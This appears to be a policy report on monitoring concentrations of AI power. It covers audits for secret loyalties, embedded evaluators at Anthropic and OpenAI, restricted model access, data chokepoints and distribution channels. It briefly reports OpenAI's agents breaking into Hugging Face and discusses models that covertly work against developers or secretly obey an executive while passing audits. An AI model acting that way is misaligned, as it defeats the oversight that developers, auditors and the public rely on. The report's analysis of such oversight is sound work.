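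Auditors also have to know that the army or ministry received the same model they examined. They can check this with a digital fingerprint of the weights, stored in several places. But developers update models often, and every update changes the fingerprint, so someone has to audit each update too.

The volume of material is another difficulty. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators had so much to read that they used AI agents for much of the analysis. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the investigators' warning that the agents they used had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." If an auditor borrowed such agents from the company under audit, the agents might also favor that company.

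A clean audit lowers the probability that a model has a secret loyalty but does not rule one out. The probability falls much further if the auditors saw the training data.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst harm could come from a model that the developer is still using only internally, and much depends on procedures that testing the model doesn't reveal. Evaluators also had limited freedom to publish. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

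On 12 September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Negotiations over publication followed. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports.

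Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, an AI evaluator, had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, who get company hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can demand redactions in categories set beforehand but can't block publication, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

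OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Apollo Research and Transluce describe their own terms more fully in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, access like that of internal risk staff, no veto on publication |
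| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months, interviews mainly with staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks from early December, OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
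| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It may examine at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI but may not publish results about it, so readers of its report will learn less about internal models, which matter most here. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. He welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

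Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out another gap to Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

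Employees have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees now have reason to be more careful about talking to evaluators.

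Evaluators may have their own reasons to please the company. Anthropic pays Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter from a group of evaluators who argued against embedding anyone who does significant business with the company. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing, equipment and workspace.

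The most substantial findings so far come from a separate project that began before the pledges. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI's own contribution to the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details would show other developers how to speed up too. That danger is real, but a company could give the same reason for withholding details that were only commercially valuable.

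Still, METR was free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody relying on public information could have raised that doubt.

By early December, METR was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators, with Transluce due to start that month. OpenAI's assessments mostly test for misbehavior by models. A test for models that work against their developer might miss one that secretly obeyed the chief executive, because in a sense that model wouldn't be working against the developer. The evaluators do have access to training data and monitoring records, which an audit for secret loyalties would need, so a later round of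 assessments could test for such loyalties directly.

### Who gets a restricted model

In 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected companies, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. Anthropic argued in its announcement that securing the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months.

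OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers in September, after classing it in *Path to Astra* as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers can use the model's full functions, and OpenAI plans to admit more.

Governments also influence who gets access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company first gave access to a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government, which knew who the partners were. The request may have been sensible, but such requests leave an administration as much room for favouritism as confidential export licences do.

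Restricting a model's release protects the public but also concentrates capability. A bank with access through Glasswing can protect its customers by repairing a flaw before criminals find it. But a hospital group or foreign ministry that Anthropic didn't choose has to wait for access, while Anthropic's own staff have it throughout. Several of the chosen companies were already among the most powerful in the world.

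Forethought recommends giving powerful cyber capabilities first to the people who defend important systems, with several people monitoring their use. For general intellectual work and strategy, it recommends access for the whole public if possible, and otherwise for many people across the developer, its auditors, the executive and the legislature. Early exclusive access gives defenders time to repair software flaws, but an early monopoly on political strategy mainly helps whoever has it. One model usually has both abilities, so OpenAI's approach of restricting functions fits this distinction better than restricting whole models, provided the restrictions work.

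### Open weights and the four-month lag

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its chokepoint over who can use the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a benefit, because it lets many people decide what a model should and shouldn't do. An opposition newspaper can run the model on its own machines, where no provider can read its questions or cut off its access. Researchers can inspect the model without asking permission, and customers can switch away from an expensive supplier.

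Opponents reply that a developer can't recall published weights, even if it discovers a dangerous ability a month later. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and nobody logs what it does afterwards. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, concluded that some future models may be too dangerous to publish for these reasons. Now that the United States has repealed its export control on weights, the decision to publish rests largely with developers and their own governments.

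Another objection is that giving away a model's weights doesn't give everyone equal power. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed* that the largest companies still control the computing power and other resources that people need to make much of an open model. If one copy of a model needs eight chips, a newspaper with eight chips can run one copy, while a ministry with 800,000 can run 100,000. One good copy may be enough for the newspaper to check a budget or draft a legal challenge, but it won't match a ministry that is reading everyone's messages.

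Open weights therefore seem to protect people best against being shut out, and worst against being outnumbered. I would expect the case for publishing to weaken as models become more dangerous in the hands of small groups, but for most models today the objection about permanence has to rest on specific abilities, such as help with weapons or hacking. -->

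## Monitoring control over data

Developers copied most news sites years ago, so an open-weight model that a newspaper runs on its own machines was probably trained partly on that newspaper's articles. The newspaper can try to keep its new articles out of the next model, with mixed success. Google's records of what people recently searched for are much harder for a competitor to obtain than news articles. A tax office's records of where those people live would hardly improve a model, but they could help a government find them.

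| Kind of data | Who can keep others out | Existing copies | What an observer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Site owners, in part, and the companies that protect their sites from bots | Many, including free archives | Each site's rules for crawlers, but not whether crawlers obey them |
| Licensed collections | Copyright owners, if the courts back them | Often, some of them pirated | That a deal exists, seldom its full terms |
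| Records of users' behaviour | The company that runs the service | Few outside the company | How many users it has, but little about how it uses the records |
| Government records about people | The agency that holds them, within the law | Often in several agencies | Published sharing agreements and court filings, but not individual searches |

### Closing the web

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and save them. A site owner can list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt. The file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it or use a false name. *terms.txt* (2026) argues that site owners are using robots.txt as if it were a licensing system, when it is a way to state preferences.

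Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text covered by these requests in several large training collections rose from almost none to more than 5%. For the most actively maintained sites, the requests covered more than a quarter of the text. Terms of service restricted 45% of one collection, C4, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

In a sample of about 1.1 million items from popular sites in an image collection, *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found that robots.txt files naming one of Anthropic's crawlers blocked it completely 97% of the time, but those files covered only 1,739 of the items. Site owners who name an AI crawler usually want to block it, but most never name one. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that only about 6% of the sites it examined blocked the crawlers that fetch pages for AI search and chatbot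 users.

The sites that restrict AI crawlers tend to be the ones developers most want. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites and found that the reputable sites restricted crawlers more and that the gap was growing. A developer that obeyed every robots.txt file would therefore collect a worse sample of the news, though the study did not test whether this makes models less accurate.

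Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove copies made earlier. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has archived the web since 2008 and gives its copies away. A new developer can still use them to teach a model English, but may struggle to get data on recent events.

Site owners can block crawlers by having their servers refuse to send pages. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites in July 2025. It also began testing a way to charge them, in which the server answers a crawler's request for a page with a price. If the crawler repeats the request with a promise to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the site owner. This lets small sites charge crawlers through a system they could not have built alone. If it became the normal way for crawlers to read the web, Cloudflare would know what every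 developer was collecting and could shut any of them out.

### Who can pay for a licence

The *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others. *Web Crawler Restrictions* attributes this to licensing agreements. News Corp, which owns the first three, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that the *Journal* reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Even if a publisher is willing to sell to everyone, few developers can afford many deals of that size.

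Copyright owners' leverage depends on the courts. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", especially when the copy serves a new purpose and doesn't damage the market for the original. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) describes two Californian rulings from June 2025 that favoured developers. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic could train a language model on books and scan print books it had bought, but he did not excuse its downloads from pirate sites. Anthropic settled the claims over those downloads for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors but warned that such copying would often be illegal.

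In the first ruling from a federal appeals court, by contrast, the AI developer lost. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, had declined to license its material to a competitor, the start-up ROSS Intelligence. ROSS then trained a search tool on memos that a third party had built from Westlaw's summaries of legal points. On 29 September 2026 the court held that this was not fair use. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes that ROSS could have trained on the judicial opinions themselves, which are free, and that the company no longer operates.

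The court took account of harm to a possible market for licensing the summaries as training data. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) notes that the California judges had refused to do so. Chhabria thought the argument was circular, because a copyright owner loses a fee only if the developer had to pay one, which is what the court has to decide. ROSS's tool didn't generate text, and the appeals court distinguished it from models that do. OpenAI has asked a New York court to rule that its own training was fair use.

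Licensing can spread money among publishers while concentrating power in a few developers. At $3,000 a work, half a million books cost $1.5 billion. Anthropic could pay that, but a university or a small company couldn't. A monitor should record both the price of a licence and whether it is exclusive, since even a non-exclusive licence shuts out most developers if only three companies can afford it.

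### The crawler that publishers can hardly refuse

A publisher that blocks OpenAI's crawler loses little traffic, but blocking Google's crawler would remove the publisher's site from Google's search results. Only 4% of the sites in *Web Crawler Restrictions* blocked Google's crawler. Google also uses what this crawler collects to write AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Computer Weekly's *Publishers can now opt out of Google AI summaries and training* explains that until 2026, a site could not stay out of the summaries without also leaving the ordinary results.

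Google offered a separate setting that let sites keep their pages out of training for its Gemini models. But in May 2025, Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified that Google's search division could still train its own AI on those pages. Google's position in search therefore gave it access to material that publishers could withhold from its competitors.

In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI features while staying in search. *CMA imposes Google publisher AI opt-out* (Mann, 2026) reports that Google must also let them opt out of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. Google has nine months to comply and must publish a report every six months for the first year. *Google ordered to let publishers in UK opt out of AI search* (Thubron) says that a site that opts out will get no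 traffic from the AI features, but that Google promises the site's ranking in ordinary search won't suffer. Outsiders could test that promise by comparing the rankings of sites that opt out with those of similar sites that don't.

The order may give publishers less bargaining power than the CMA hopes. *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches. When a summary appeared, users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits and a source in the summary in only 1%. When none appeared, they clicked an ordinary result in 15%. A publisher that opts out alone gives up its share of the clicks on summary sources and doesn't regain the missing clicks on ordinary results, because Google can summarise someone else's article. To gain bargaining power, publishers would have to opt out together or have information that nobody else does. The summaries may not have caused the whole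 difference in clicks, since the searches that produce them may differ from those that don't.

### Meta and Scale AI

Scale AI pays people to label and write examples for training models. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of it for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Scale's customers included several of Meta's competitors, which often gave Scale confidential data and prototype products. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) reports that these competitors feared Meta would learn their research priorities. This panopticon effect worried them more than losing their supply of data.

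Google, the largest customer, had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly a sixth of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Within days of the news, Google was talking to other suppliers and planning to leave all its key contracts with Scale. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also pulling back. OpenAI left too, but a spokesperson said it had already been winding down the relationship because it needed more specialised help (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

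Other suppliers gained quickly. The chief executive of one, Handshake, claimed that demand had tripled overnight, though he stood to benefit from saying so. A month after the deal, Scale dismissed about 200 employees (14% of its staff) and 500 contractors, which its management blamed on over-expansion. Jackson (2025), in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*, mentions that Scale had also given customers reason to leave by keeping confidential training material for Meta, Google and xAI in documents that anyone could open.

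Scale AI has stayed in business. Mint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports further cuts in 2026 to the team that serves leading AI developers, but also a forecast of more than $1 billion in revenue, helped by work for large companies and governments. In July 2026, Scale AI (2026) announced a new chief executive from Google's cloud business and said Wang still chairs its board.

By the definition used here, Scale was not a chokepoint, because its largest customer could start replacing it within a week. This fits the finding by Cen and colleagues that business links are less concentrated in data than in hardware. But a supplier that is easy to replace can still learn a great deal about its customers before they leave, and moving to another shared supplier doesn't remove that risk. Mercor, which gained business from Scale's troubles, confirmed a security breach in 2026. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly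 pauses work with Mercor* reports that Meta suspended its projects there while other developers reconsidered theirs.

### Is data a weaker chokepoint than compute?

Data is usually considered harder to control than chips because, unlike chips, it can be copied. Even a company that requires user accounts for access may fail to prevent copying. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use as training data.

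Developers can also generate data. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its larger model R1, and the small models became much better at mathematics. This works best where a program can check the answers. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models deteriorate when each generation is trained only on the previous one's output, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original human data in the training data prevents this. Synthetic data can therefore supplement human data but not replace it.

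Developers that are short of text can generate more, but this takes chips, so they still face the chokepoint in chip supply. They can't make up for a shortage of chips with more text.

Records of users' behaviour are the best example of data that a company can keep from its competitors. Crawlers can't reach these records, and models can't generate a substitute because they can't reliably predict what millions of people will want. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta noted that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing does in over 17 years. In September 2025, he ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, and Google appealed. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation that covers Google's use of creators' videos on YouTube, which it owns, to train AI while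 YouTube's rules keep competing developers from doing the same.

Even companies with billions of users may lack the records they need. To improve its AI, Meta began collecting detailed data in April 2026 on how its employees used their computers. It paused the programme in June after employee data became visible across the company (TechSpot, 2026).

For training a general-purpose model, data looks like the weaker chokepoint, and web text is the weakest part of it. But for search, advertising and anything else that depends on predicting people's behavior, a competitor might find it easier to buy chips than to obtain ten years of users' clicks. A monitor can't measure that advantage from outside, so it would have to ask the company which records it uses for training and whether anyone else could buy something similar.

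### When governments join their records

A tax office keeps records of where people live and who employs them, a health programme keeps records of their illnesses, and an immigration agency keeps records of whether they may stay in the country. With a shared identifier such as a Social Security number, a government can combine these records into one profile of each person. This doesn't require an advanced model, although AI makes the profiles easier to search.

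A government can use joined records to catch people who claim benefits under two names, but also to punish opponents without breaking the law. Suppose one taxpayer in fifty has made an error serious enough to prosecute. A list of 10,000 donors to an opposition party would then include about 200 people whom the government could charge, and each case might look justified. The bias would show only if someone compared the prosecution rate among donors with the rate among similar people who hadn't donated.

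In March 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to remove barriers to sharing data with one another. The next month, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the addresses of people it wanted to find, and the acting IRS head resigned soon afterwards. Tax law allows such disclosures for some criminal investigations, but the requesting agency must supply the person's name and address. ICE requested the addresses of 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS sent it roughly 47,000.

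On 21 November 2025, in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked further sharing while the case continued. In February 2026, she found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", in about nine of ten disclosures, because it hadn't checked that ICE's requests contained a proper address. A judge in Massachusetts also barred ICE from using the addresses it already had. But that same month, an appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement in a separate lawsuit by immigrants' groups. The courts had therefore not settled whether such sharing could be lawful.

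The blocking order came more than three months after the IRS had sent the addresses. A court can forbid an agency to use a file, but it can't make officials forget an address or easily prove that nobody kept a copy. An overseer would therefore need to see a request before the data is sent, and to have logs of later searches that the agency can't alter. Much of what the public knows about this sharing comes from documents the government had to file in court.

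## Monitoring the channels through which AI reaches users

Few people deal directly with the developer of an AI model. They talk to an assistant on their phone, on a search page or in a messaging app, or they use software whose maker pays a developer for access to a model through an API. Each of these channels has an owner, and the owner of a popular one collects records of what its users do and decides which models they can use there.

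| Channel | Owner | Whom it can refuse | How it can steer users | What it can charge | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | The model's developer | Software makers | Sends requests to a different model | A price per word processed | Requests and answers |
| Cloud marketplace | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Developers; business customers | Recommends some models over others | Commission; discounts on a bundle | Who uses which model, and how much |
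| App store | Apple, Google | Apps | Charts, search results | Commission on sales | Downloads and payments, not conversations |
| Phone or search default | Apple, Google, Samsung | Assistants that want the main button | Chooses who answers first | A fee for the default position | Often the question itself |
| Messaging platform | Meta and others | Assistants' accounts | Puts its own assistant at the top | A fee per message | At least who writes to which assistant, and how often |
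| Model hub | Hugging Face | People who publish or download models | Lists of popular models | Hosting and business services | Searches and downloads |

Refusal is the easiest of these to notice. From 1 December 2026, Google redirects requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) warns that customers' software will keep working while its answers and costs change. OpenAI instead switches old models off. It retires GPT-5 mini on 11 December, and the replacement it recommends costs four times as much for input, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A cheaper model may be adequate, but customers who follow the recommendation pay more even though OpenAI has not raised any price.

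Rankings are harder to check. Anyone can record the App Store's charts every day, but only Apple knows the formula behind them. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple, claiming among other things that the App Store favoured ChatGPT over xAI's Grok, which Apple denied.

### How to measure dependence on a channel

Users who lose a channel have the owner's notice period to find another, just as a factory that loses a supplier has its stocks. An analyst needs four pieces of information:

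1. The share of users who reach the service through the channel, leaving out those who already use another one.
2. The time and money needed to switch, estimated separately for users and for the businesses that serve them.
3. The notice the owner must give before cutting anyone off. This is often in a private contract.
4. Whether anyone has tested an alternative by doing real work on it.

The time without service is then

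days lost = days needed to switch − days of notice

or zero if the notice is longer. Suppose a hospital's 2,000 staff use one assistant, the supplier must give 30 days' notice, and the hospital would need 90 days to approve and install another. The staff would go 60 days without an assistant, a loss of 120,000 staff-days. If the hospital had already tested a second assistant and could switch in ten days, it would lose nothing.

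Switching to an untested alternative can take longer than it seems. Many developers copy the format of OpenAI's API, but changing models may still require more than changing a name. TecAdmin lists settings that GPT-5 accepted but some of OpenAI's own newer models reject.

The law does little to ensure that customers get notice before a provider cuts them off. The EU's Data Act makes it easier to leave a cloud provider, but *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the Act's switching rules don't protect customers whose provider stops supplying them.

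The customer may also be a state. In *Architectures of AI*, Hammond-Errey (2026) argues that technology companies could pressure smaller countries over whether to go to war, for example by withdrawing services during a conflict. She says companies are increasingly able to do this, and her evidence is mostly about how much governments rely on them. Monitors could assess a particular country's exposure by measuring how much notice its defence ministry would get before losing a service and which alternatives it has tested.

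### Influence over what people believe

A channel owner who shuts someone out usually gets a complaint, but someone who changes an assistant's answers may not, because each user sees only their own conversation.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) reports experiments in which people talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Participants rated their preference on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025, opposing voters moved by about ten points.

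*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 707 political issues. Extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring the argument to the individual added much less. The most persuasive combination moved opinions by 15.9 points out of 100 on average. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Since training had the largest effect, developers can probably increase an assistant's persuasiveness more by training it than their customers can by writing instructions.

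In both studies the chatbot openly argued for a position. Fisher and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary use in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). They gave 299 Americans an assistant with a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or no slant, and asked them to form opinions on unfamiliar topics and divide a city's budget. After a few exchanges, both Democrats and Republicans tended to move toward the assistant's slant, even when it conflicted with their party's views. People who reported knowing more about AI moved less.

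To see what this could mean for an election, suppose an assistant reaches a share *s* of voters and persuades a fraction *d* of them to switch from one candidate to the other. The gap between the candidates changes by

2 × *s* × *d*

because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If the assistant reaches 30% of voters and 3% of those switch, the gap changes by 1.8 percentage points, about the winning margin in Poland's 2025 presidential run-off.

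Three per cent may well be too high. A ten-point move on a rating scale doesn't mean that a tenth of people would vote differently, and the participants were paid for their attention. Outside an experiment, people also hear from friends, newspapers and competing assistants. The assumed reach could also be too high. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, only 7% of people used chatbots for news each week, though Google claimed that two billion people a month saw its AI Overviews. The calculation still shows why the number of assistants matters, because the effects of ten competing assistants with different slants would partly cancel out. That wouldn't happen if one assistant answered most questions.

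One change to an AI assistant's instructions can alter all its answers at once. In May 2025 Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish them in future. Users noticed within hours because the replies were absurd. To detect subtler changes, a monitor could ask each major assistant the same several hundred questions every day, swap the names of parties and candidates, and compare the answers. This would catch a slant in the answers given to everyone, but it could miss one aimed at particular users.

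### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, lets customers choose models from several developers, including OpenAI. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. According to Fortune (2026), the aim was a coding tool that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models such as Astra. It complained that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. Both companies now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited time after a change of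 ownership.

Outsiders couldn't read that clause, but they had other warnings. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that the partnership Cursor and SpaceX announced in April 2026 gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor. Anthropic had also set a precedent in June 2025 when it restricted another coding tool, Windsurf, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, and two months later Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude. An observer at the time of the SpaceX announcement could reasonably have predicted that OpenAI would reconsider supplying a tool that Musk might soon own.

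Cursor's customers had 76 days' notice, compared with the six months OpenAI usually gives when it retires a widely available model, but most of them needed far less time. *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* (International Business Times) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%. He had a reason to play down the loss, but customers could switch to Claude or Grok inside the same program within minutes. They could also have kept using OpenAI's models by paying OpenAI directly, although *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that some of Cursor's features wouldn't have worked that way.

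Some of the alternatives also had weaknesses. Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor told congressional committees it might phase out such models. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, but it rents a large amount of that power from SpaceX.

OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new date, and on 2 December it announced an agreement that keeps its models in the program, now called Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement adds Astra and stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their answers. Neither company has explained what those protections are. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*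 relays speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to gain OpenAI as a data-centre customer. Without seeing the terms, outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX resolved a real safety concern or the two companies just made a better deal.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models. UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal* repeats Nvidia's figures of more than 18 million users, 200,000 companies and at least 3 million models. Nvidia announced in early September 2026 that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion.

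In late October, Reuters reported that the US Department of Justice had asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. According to the report, which NDTV carried as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, the questions came alongside a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. The department may take no action, and Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

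Nvidia had been moving toward this position for years. It invested in Hugging Face in 2023. It later bought Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips work more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose free software helps run many of the world's supercomputers. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators have also asked whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce chips to customers who bought its networking equipment. If so, it would have been using one chokepoint to build another. Anyone who followed Nvidia's purchases as well as its share of chip sales could have seen it gaining control of the software between its chips and their users.

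Users can leave Hugging Face fairly easily if they prepare. A company that relies on 20 models of 200 gigabytes each can copy them all over a one-gigabit connection in about nine hours, and the copies will keep working whatever Nvidia does. Developers in mainland China, who lost normal access to the site in 2023, use copies of it and a rival hub run by Alibaba. New models are a bigger problem, because people publish them where others will look. Much software also downloads models from Hugging Face by default. Cen and colleagues distribute their map of the AI industry through Hugging Face, so researchers studying Nvidia's power may soon have to download that data from a site Nvidia owns.

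Jensen Huang has promised that the site will stay open to the whole industry and won't require Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Researchers could check this by recording now where models designed for competitors' chips appear in search results and how fast they download, then repeating the measurements after the purchase. But they couldn't check what Nvidia learns from the site's private records. For example, Nvidia could identify customers it might lose by seeing whose downloads of software for AMD's chips suddenly rise.

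### Meta and WhatsApp

WhatsApp has more than three billion users. In October 2025 its owner, Meta, changed WhatsApp's business terms to ban companies whose main product there was a general AI assistant. OpenAI, which had reached more than 50 million people through WhatsApp, left when the ban took effect in January 2026, while Meta's own assistant stayed on the platform.

Observers had about three months' notice of the ban and earlier signs of a conflict of interest. Meta had added its assistant to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025, and by July Italy's competition authority was investigating whether Meta had abused its position by doing so.

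ChatGPT users could install OpenAI's own app in a few minutes, and could keep their old conversations if they linked an account first. Users of Microsoft's Copilot had to export theirs. WhatsApp's ban was much more serious for start-ups such as Luzia, which had built an assistant around WhatsApp and couldn't move its three billion users to another app. An analyst who measured only how long users needed to switch would have missed most of the harm.

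The Italian authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban, and the European Commission opened its own case. Meta then offered to readmit competitors in Europe for a fee. In Italy the fee was initially about six euro cents a reply. At ten replies a day, a competitor would have owed Meta about €18 a month for a user who probably paid the competitor nothing.

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms while its investigation continued. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee unsustainable for competitors (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta had five days to comply and faced fines of up to 10% of its global revenue. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest.

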